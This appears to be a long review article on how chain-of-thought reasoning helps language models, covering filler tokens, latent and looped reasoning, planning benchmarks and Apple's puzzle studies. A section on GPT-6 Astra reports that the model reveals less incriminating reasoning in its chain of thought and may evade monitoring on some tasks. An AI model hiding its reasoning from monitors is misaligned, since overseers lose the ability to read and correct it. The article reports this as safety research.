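Suppose B happens 90% of the time when A does, and C happens 80% of the time with B and 10% of the time without it. The correct probability of C given A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If B happens 20% of the time overall, C happens 24% of the time overall. A model that has never seen A and C together may give an answer near 24%, C's overall rate. Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this result for variables linked in a chain.

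Prystawski et al. (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data from networks of linked yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only some of the variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. When asked about those pairs, the models estimated the probabilities more accurately if they first generated the variables in between. This helped only when each training example showed variables that were closely linked. Generating irrelevant variables first did not help.

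This explanation doesn't depend on the number of layers, since a deeper model trained on the same data would still lack the direct link between A and C. The content of the steps matters because B has to be the right fact. Their meaning matters less if, as Kambhampati suggests, steps mainly help the model recall what it has learned. The experiment used artificial data and a small model, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it contributes to the gain in commercial models.

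### Replacing the words with dots

To test whether extra forward passes alone explain the gain, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to precede each answer with a row of dots as long as the equation that would solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as for direct answers. Asking for the worked steps after the answer didn't help either, although the examples in the prompt contained the same reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues also found that dots did not improve the answers of a large Anthropic model.

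Those models had never learned to use dots. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to process special "pause" tokens before answering. The model improved on eight of nine tasks, but only if both its initial training and its fine-tuning included pauses. Its score rose by 18 points on a reading comprehension test but only 1 point on GSM8K, where written steps usually help most.

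Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) got a much stronger effect in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The items were short sequences of digits, and sums wrapped round at 10, so 3, 8 and 9 would add up to zero. The task is hard in one pass because attention compares items in pairs, not in threes. As the lists grew longer, the model's direct answers became much less accurate, but with a row of dots before the answer it solved the task almost perfectly.

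The model needed special training to do this. Pfau and colleagues trained it on a mix of examples containing dots and examples with written sums of pairs in place of the dots. The sums did not depend on one another, so the model could compute them all at once. When the written examples had steps that built on earlier steps, the model did not learn to use the dots.

The structure of a transformer explains this difference. Each dot adds a position where the layers can do some work, such as checking one pair of items, and the answer's position can collect all the results. But a dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it can't carry the last layer's result back to the first layer, as a written number can. Dots therefore let the model do more computations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. In theory, a model with a polynomial number of dots still can't solve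 problems outside TC⁰, so dots would not help it track five cups through a long series of swaps.

Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought means anything. The dot experiment supports this as a possibility, since the model did the computation without readable steps. Because that model's training was so unusual, the experiment does not show that the words in an ordinary model's chain of thought are only filler.

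Newer models can benefit from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition math problems without writing out any reasoning. Adding a counting sequence before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Extra token positions alone can therefore improve a strong model's answers, though 6 percentage points is much less than most models gain from writing out steps on competition problems.

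### Passing on numbers instead of words

A model can also return its intermediate results to the first layer without turning them into words. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, the model uses the last layer's output, a list of numbers, to choose a token, and the next pass starts from another list of numbers that represents this token. Coconut skips the token and feeds the last layer's list, which the paper calls a continuous thought, straight into the next pass.

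A continuous thought can carry more information than a word. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per position, whereas choosing one of its 50,257 tokens conveys less than 16 bits. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can therefore keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved that this can save steps. A two-layer transformer can tell whether a path connects two points in a network using about as many continuous thoughts as there are links on the shortest route between the two points farthest apart. The best known method with written tokens needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points.

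Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on ordinary written steps. They then replaced the first step with continuous thoughts, then the second, and so on until no written steps remained. They tested the model on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through invented categories. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the model produced before the answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
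|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens, after the same gradual training | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Nothing, after the same gradual training | 21.6 | 95.5 |

On ProsQA, the gradual training accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since the model did almost as well with nothing in place of the steps. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model was exploring several paths in its continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts scored 10.0 points higher than pause tokens, which suggests that returning the numbers to the first layer helped. They scored 8.8 points lower than written steps but used about a third as many tokens.

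Without the gradual training, continuous thoughts scored only 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below direct answers. The written steps mattered during training, even where the finished model no longer wrote them, because they gave the model intermediate results to imitate. It could not learn equally useful continuous thoughts from the final answers alone.

### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. This makes each forward pass longer instead of adding more passes. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

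Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Its first two layers turn the context into a set of numbers, e. Four middle layers, R, then update a second set of numbers, s, which starts as random noise. After r rounds, two final layers, C, turn s into probabilities for the next token:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

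p = C(sᵣ)

With 32 rounds, the data pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight different ones. The number of rounds varied at random during training, so a user can change it later without retraining. Unlike Coconut, this method does not need worked solutions to learn from. Scores on reasoning tests rose with the number of rounds, and they kept rising on harder tests after levelling off on easier ones.

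The model could still write steps on the arithmetic tests, so these scores do not show that the loops replaced written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) made the same model answer arithmetic problems without writing steps. Extra rounds then helped only slightly, and the results stayed far below those of models that wrote out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the loops and found little sign of a step-by-step calculation.

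In theory, loops suit problems like tracking the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can track any fixed number of cups if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps. Doubling the number of swaps requires only a fixed number of extra layers, while a model that writes the order after every swap has to write twice as much. In their experiments, the depth that trained models needed closely matched the theory.

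Larger training runs have also made loops more practical. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a series of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on a range of tests. Further experiments suggested that the loops helped the models combine the facts they had, but not store more of them. Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose developer released its weights in 2026, is another looped model.

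A fixed number of loops still gives a fixed depth, so a sufficiently long calculation has to continue in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a safety argument on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If an ordinary transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down, people have a chance to read those steps. This argument becomes weaker as models become able to do more work between one token and the next.

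Ordinary models are also getting better at answering directly. In another post from 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, without writing any reasoning, could solve half of the math problems that take people about 3.5 minutes. He estimated that this time was doubling about every nine months. The human times are rough because he had the model estimate them.

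OpenAI reported a similar trend in November 2026 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues. Models reason better without written steps if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Better prediction can therefore reduce the need for written steps even in a model without loops.

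### What is known about GPT-6 Astra?

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the article relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning a model does in its internal numbers, which people can't readily understand.

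Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that this suggests Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released that model, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a number of layers. They also can't tell from it whether Astra loops, because a model could reach twice GPT-4's depth by running the same layers twice or by having more of them.

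Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI conceded. Hashim wrote that Pachocki had not denied using recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, stated that OpenAI had used it in part of the model. He reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. On December 5, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

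OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The overview does not mention recurrent depth. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that Astra can probably evade monitoring only on tasks that need less reasoning.

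OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to causes other than architecture. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes a post by Pachocki saying that monitoring is getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, blamed the models' growing intelligence rather than their architecture. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki added that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and that better initial training has made models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. OpenAI's November study partly complicates this account, because it found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning.

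The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka examined the reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he thinks Astra's shorter chains of thought have a simpler explanation, which is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so writes less to correct itself. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, but nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning. Raschka found no evidence that looping had caused the decline in monitorability. To test this, OpenAI could compare models that differ only in whether they loop, or change the number of loops in one model and measure how much it still needs to write.

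## Does the model follow a general procedure or repeat familiar patterns?

With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can. A trained model might do this, or it might write steps that resemble those in similar training problems. Either approach can give right answers on familiar problems. The difference appears on out-of-distribution problems, which are unlike the examples in the model's training or prompt. For example, someone who has only memorised a few dozen sums can't add longer numbers, because that requires knowing how to carry digits.

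### Teaching a model to stack blocks

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. The task is to rearrange labelled blocks into given stacks, moving one block at a time. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, used it to find out whether worked examples in a prompt teach a model a procedure.

In the simplest problems, every block started on the table and the goal was a single stack. To solve one, a model only has to find the bottom block and then add the others in the goal's order. The examples in the prompts showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems required stacks of 3 to 20.

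The prompts ranged from general to specific. "Let's think step by step" can be used with any question, and a "progression proof" with any planning problem. For each move, the progression proof described the blocks before and after and explained why the rules allowed the move. Another prompt taught the model to put all the blocks on the table and then build the stacks, a method that solves every Blocksworld problem. A narrower one covered only problems in which the blocks start on the table. The results table gives the percentage of 261 single-stack problems that each model solved.

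| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Method for all of Blocksworld | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Method for single stacks only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the method for 20 blocks is the same as for three. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples instead of learning the procedure. An ordinary planning program solves all of these problems.

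They also argue that only the most specific prompt gave a large improvement. The table supports this less well, since GPT-4 did almost as well with the prompt for all of Blocksworld, and Claude did better with it. The decline with height is therefore the stronger evidence. Because of this decline, a prompt helps on far fewer problems than its author would expect, and someone has to write new examples for each narrow type of problem.

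Stechly and colleagues found similar declines on longer versions of two other tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and simplifying nested arithmetic expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)). As the word lists grew, GPT-4 Turbo's answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Accuracy held up better when the model tracked a coin through a series of flips. It was perfect up to four flips and stayed above 90% until about 30.

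A model could also fail on long problems because small errors add up. To rule this out, Stechly and colleagues tested five models on all 118 one-digit calculations that could occur in the nested sums, and every model got all of them right. But they tested each calculation by itself. In a long expression, a model can also make mistakes in finding the innermost brackets or copying the rest of the expression.

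### How later models score on planning

Reasoning models have since become much better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, using eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked their plans.

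A second version of every problem replaced all the names with random strings, so that words such as "stack" could not help. The renaming makes no difference to Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won one of the competition's contests. The figures are numbers of problems solved.

| System | All domains (of 360) | All domains, random names | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, random names |
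|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only one to four fewer problems in each than with the normal names, so familiar words can't explain these results.

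The claim that language models can't plan is out of date, but the 2024 finding about worked examples may still hold. Corrêa and colleagues took the examples in their prompts from other domains, so the models could not have learned Blocksworld from them. On Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and then built the stacks, the method Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach. It seems to have learned this method in training rather than from the prompt.

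Other recent tests suggest models still differ a lot. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, an older planning test with much smaller problems. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a planning program.

Procedures that models learn can also have a limited range. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan for a Blocksworld problem. In their main problems, each tower contained at most one of the blocks needed for the new stack. Clearing a block out of the way takes two actions, and so does adding a block to the new stack, so the length of the shortest plan is:

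C = Σ 2 · d(b) + 2 · (k − 1)

Here k is the number of blocks in the new stack and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of block b at the start. The bottom block of the new stack is already on the table and stays there. If the new stack has three blocks, which start with 4, 3 and 5 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 12 + 2 × 2 = 28 actions.

Gemini's detailed results are more modest than the paper's summary, which describes its plans as almost perfectly optimal. In problems with up to 220 goal blocks, about 58% of its plans worked and 21% were optimal, meaning as short as possible, including some for more than 100 goal blocks. When each tower contained two of the needed blocks, about 58% still worked, but only 10% were optimal, and working plans were typically 25–35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model has learned an efficient method for independent towers and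 uses a cruder one when the needed blocks get in each other's way.

### Models trained only on letter puzzles

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data commercial models were trained on, so it is hard to tell which problems are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on artificial data.

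The problems used two operations on short strings of letters. The first operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A problem could require both operations in turn, and the chain of thought showed the string after each one.

The models were perfect on the combinations of operations they had trained on. When they had to combine familiar operations in a new way, only 0.01% of their responses were entirely correct. In one test, the models had learned three of the four possible pairs of operations and then had to apply the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. They wrote the correct steps every time, but almost always gave the wrong answer.

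Some models also gave correct answers after writing the wrong steps. They had been trained to apply the two operations in one order and were then asked to apply them in the other. They always wrote the steps in the order they had learned, but every answer was correct because the order doesn't affect the result. For example, APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

Changes in length and format caused failures too. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps could not solve problems with a different number. Adding random tokens to the question also lowered accuracy, especially when they were placed among the letters or the names of the operations.

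Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem about how far accuracy can fall:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected error on new problems, R_train is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

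The theorem limits how large the error can be but does not show that it will be large. If the training problems all have four letters and the test problems all have three, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. This is more than the largest possible error, so the theorem is consistent with anything from complete failure to a perfect score, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

Such models may not represent commercial ones. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures, especially those of smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. Zhao and colleagues reply that model size hardly changed their results, and that existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the letter puzzles.

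The narrow training data may matter more than the model's size. A model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that strings can have any other length. Commercial models are trained on problems of many kinds and lengths, which could teach them more general procedures. Fine-tuning a large model on letter puzzles doesn't answer this objection, because the model still learns those particular operations from equally narrow examples.

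The letter models quickly learned a new combination of operations when it made up only 0.015% of additional training data. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models depend on similar patterns in their data. It could equally mean that the models had learned most of what they needed and lacked only a hint that the operations could be combined differently.

Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis is also hard to test on commercial models whose training data are secret. If such a model solves an unusual problem, a critic can say that its training data must have included something similar. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure how much a new question differs from data they can't see.

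### Is the model imitating reasoning?

In *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, Shao and Cheng (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that asking for steps constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning, and that the resulting gain in accuracy doesn't require any abstract reasoning. In their account, a model's training data contain many worked solutions, so a request for steps makes similar text more likely, and each step narrows down what is likely to come next. Accuracy rises because text of this kind often ends in a right answer.

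Shao and Cheng take true reasoning to include working with abstract symbols, understanding causes, and applying principles to problems with a new structure. They expect a model to add three-digit numbers by copying the way people carry digits, but to fail if the sum uses a completely unfamiliar system of symbols. They also predict that models will be sensitive to wording and write plausible but invalid arguments.

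Shao and Cheng show that imitation could explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, but they report no experiments and don't establish that it does. A model trained to predict text could also learn a procedure, because the most reliable way to predict the next line of a long addition is to do the addition. If a model carries correctly for numbers of any length, it is following the procedure, even if we also call that imitation.

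The planning problems with random names come fairly close to testing their prediction, and the results vary by model. Random names reduced the number of problems solved from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 20 to none for GPT-4.1. However, the problems were still written in a formal planning language that the models could already use, so the system of symbols was not wholly new.

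Kambhampati takes a less absolute view, telling Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He thinks they probably do not learn the underlying algorithm most of the time, and that newer models can handle longer problems because they have learned from more examples and better training signals. He calls the length of the problems a model can handle its "inference horizon".

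### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence for such a limit came from Apple researchers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could gradually enlarge without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
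| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was based on. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

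On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero, although the reasoning models handled larger puzzles before this happened.

At first, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got larger, but near the point where accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign that extra computation stops helping such models beyond a certain difficulty.

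Shojaee and colleagues put the solution methods for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry them out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it did without the methods. Since finding a method should be harder than following one, they concluded that the models have trouble executing exact steps.

The number of moves does not explain every failure. Claude solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It usually failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and often made its first mistake by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few of them in training. If so, familiarity affects these models' performance more than length does, as the pattern account predicts.

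### Replies to Apple

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that some solutions were too long to fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk Hanoi solution takes some 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

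The token limit can't explain the main result, though. Most models failed before nine disks, and a nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000 tokens for the moves. Lawsen concedes this but argues that models stop early because they treat long answers as undesirable. He points to outputs that broke off with a remark about length. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes well before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Models that had only stopped writing early would leave a correct but incomplete list.

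Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and several almost always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The program is also a standard exercise that probably appears many times in their training data, so writing it shows that a model can express the method in code but not that it can carry out the steps itself.

The clearest mistake in the original tests was including River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across, but the models still got a zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

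Lawsen's objection to the Blocks World test remains unanswered. The prompt required the fewest moves, but the checking program accepted any correct solution. Finding the fewest moves is much harder than finding a reasonably short plan, so the models may have spent effort on a requirement that the program did not check.

Other critics objected that the models could use only text. According to *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025), Khan and colleagues argue that such tests reveal a failure to execute a solution under restrictive conditions rather than an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, much as a mathematics teacher may require students to integrate by hand even though software can do it. Both positions are reasonable, because the result matters less to a user who can give the model tools than to someone who wants to know what its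 chain of thought can do.

The falling effort also has more than one explanation. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) interprets it as a sign that models implicitly recognise they can't finish and so reduce their effort. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue".

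### Small errors over many moves

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if it uses the right method throughout, because small errors compound over many steps. In one of Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle 18.2% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every move, it got about 99.3% of its moves right. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with the same accuracy per move it would solve 66% of six-disk puzzles, 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles.

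*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had shuffled labels, which made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors add up. The same happened when models had to choose numbers from a list, even though the prompt explained the algorithm in detail. Accumulated errors would also explain why giving models the method did not help in Apple's tests, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips.

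Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in R1's choice of tokens caused its collapse. They made R1 always choose its most probable token, but it still collapsed, and it failed slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. The test rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

A constant error rate per move can't explain all the results, because the first error would then come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the puzzle. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Some models evidently become less accurate on each move as the puzzle gets larger or less familiar.

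### Have newer models overcome the limit?

No one appears to have published a rerun of Apple's four puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, so Bubeck's statement remains untested on the original tasks. The closest comparison is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose nine tasks include the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, typically failed between the first and third levels of difficulty on tasks with many steps or constraints. The stronger models also failed, but at higher levels. GPT-5 Pro solved most tasks reliably up to the fifth or sixth level, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to matching it.

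*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two models recent enough to bear on Bubeck's claim, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, though on a different task. The problems increased in depth, which is roughly how many steps in sequence each one requires. At depth 15, without tools, Sol answered all 10 problems correctly and Opus 6. At depth 127, each got 3 out of 100. At depth 255, Sol got one right and Opus none, which is about what a trivial guess would achieve.

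When the models could use tools, accuracy stayed high on deep problems, with 44 out of 50 correct in one test. This suggests that the long calculation was the main obstacle, since the models could set up the problem well enough for a program to solve it. Bubeck could still be right that newer models no longer reduce their effort on hard puzzles, but accuracy continues to collapse on long chains of steps in models released after GPT-5.5.

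### When writing a proof lowers accuracy

If long chains give a model more chances to go wrong, it might do better on some tasks by answering immediately. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested this with more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "if". The model had to decide whether each statement was true. Each came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

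Researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model, one to write the proof before answering and the other to answer directly. They trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

Tong and colleagues describe a type of problem by its breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, and depth is the number of steps needed to settle one. Their paper's title compares broad, shallow tasks to a boule (a round loaf) and narrow, deep tasks to a baguette.

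| Type of statement | Breadth and depth | Usually more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement in propositional logic | Broadest, fairly shallow | Writing a proof |
| Statements that use only "if … then" | Broad, fairly shallow | Writing a proof |
| Conclusions that use only "or" | Narrowest | Answering directly |
| Pigeonhole problems | Fairly narrow, deepest | Answering directly |

Pigeonhole problems rely on the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. This is obvious to people, but its formal proof can become extremely long. On these problems, a model with 7 billion parameters was up to 50 points less accurate when it wrote proofs. Models from three developers showed the same pattern.

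This is surprising because a transformer should need written steps most on deep problems. Tong and colleagues found that models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but often didn't finish their proofs on deep problems. An unfinished proof gives no answer, whereas a model that answers directly can still guess right. Part of the 50-point difference may therefore come from the true-or-false format, since guessing would help much less on a question with many possible answers.

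Tong and colleagues looked for a more general reason by training one-layer transformers on a simpler task. They arranged symbols in separate chains, and each model had to decide whether one symbol led to another. The model trained on pairs that were close together and was then tested on pairs further apart. In one version, it had to go through every symbol in a chain before it answered.

More chains made the task broader. Models that answered directly learned associations that worked only for the distances they were trained on, and their accuracy on new distances fell roughly with the square of the number of chains. Models that listed the symbols stayed highly accurate because listing turned each new problem into something close to a familiar one.

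Longer chains made the task deeper, and writing the list then hindered the model. It had to find one relevant symbol among many, and the signal from that symbol weakened as the list grew. When the model answered directly, the greatest depth it could handle grew in proportion to H, the number of values it stores for each symbol. When it wrote the list, that depth grew only in proportion to √H, so doubling H raised it by about 40% instead of doubling it.

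Tong and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains the logic results, where endless proofs were a major problem. Their models also learned from fixed formal proofs, while commercial reasoning models develop their own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning and may learn when to stop or take a shortcut. But the results show that training a model on correct, complete proofs is not enough to make it produce longer ones.

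### What does failure on longer problems show?

Failure on a long problem shows that a model can't reliably complete it in text, but not why. The model may lack a general method, or it may have one but occasionally make a mistake, lose track of a long context or stop too soon. Any of these can make accuracy fall in the same way as problems get longer, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

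Failure on short, unfamiliar problems is better evidence that a model lacks a general method than failure on long ones. Small errors have little chance to add up in an 11-move River Crossing puzzle or a three-letter string. The type of mistake is also evidence. A model that drops a letter because all its training strings had four letters is repeating a pattern, whereas one misplaced disk after 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi looks more like a slip.

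Success on long problems is also limited evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have memorised its Blocksworld plans, because the problems were new, but it may have learned the method in training. Applying a known method to new cases is still following a real procedure, which the strictest version of the imitation account does not predict. The Blocksworld scores don't measure whether a model can also work out an unfamiliar method. Apple's puzzles don't rule out that ability, since they mainly test long, exact execution. A model can be weak at such execution and still find a new mathematical argument, as an OpenAI model did in May 2026 when it solved a famous open problem.

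Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. A model that makes one mistake every 150 steps is about as unhelpful as one with no method to someone who needs a correct 500-step plan, unless an outside program catches the mistakes.

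## Do the written steps have to be correct?

Researchers have tested how much correct steps matter by putting errors into prompt examples, training data, and chains that a model is still writing. Faulty prompt examples do surprisingly little harm, but an error in the chain a model is writing can make its answer wrong, especially if the model is small.

### Worked examples with faulty steps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples in a prompt so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The faulty steps subtract 32 from 42 to get 10, add 35 to get 45, then subtract an unexplained 6 to get 39.

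A version of GPT-3 answered 39.5% of GSM8K questions correctly when the examples in its prompt had faulty steps, compared with 48.5% when the steps were valid and 15.4% when it answered directly. The faulty examples produced about 73% of the improvement that the valid ones did. The paper's figure of 80–90% is higher because it compares total scores, which include the accuracy the model reached without steps.

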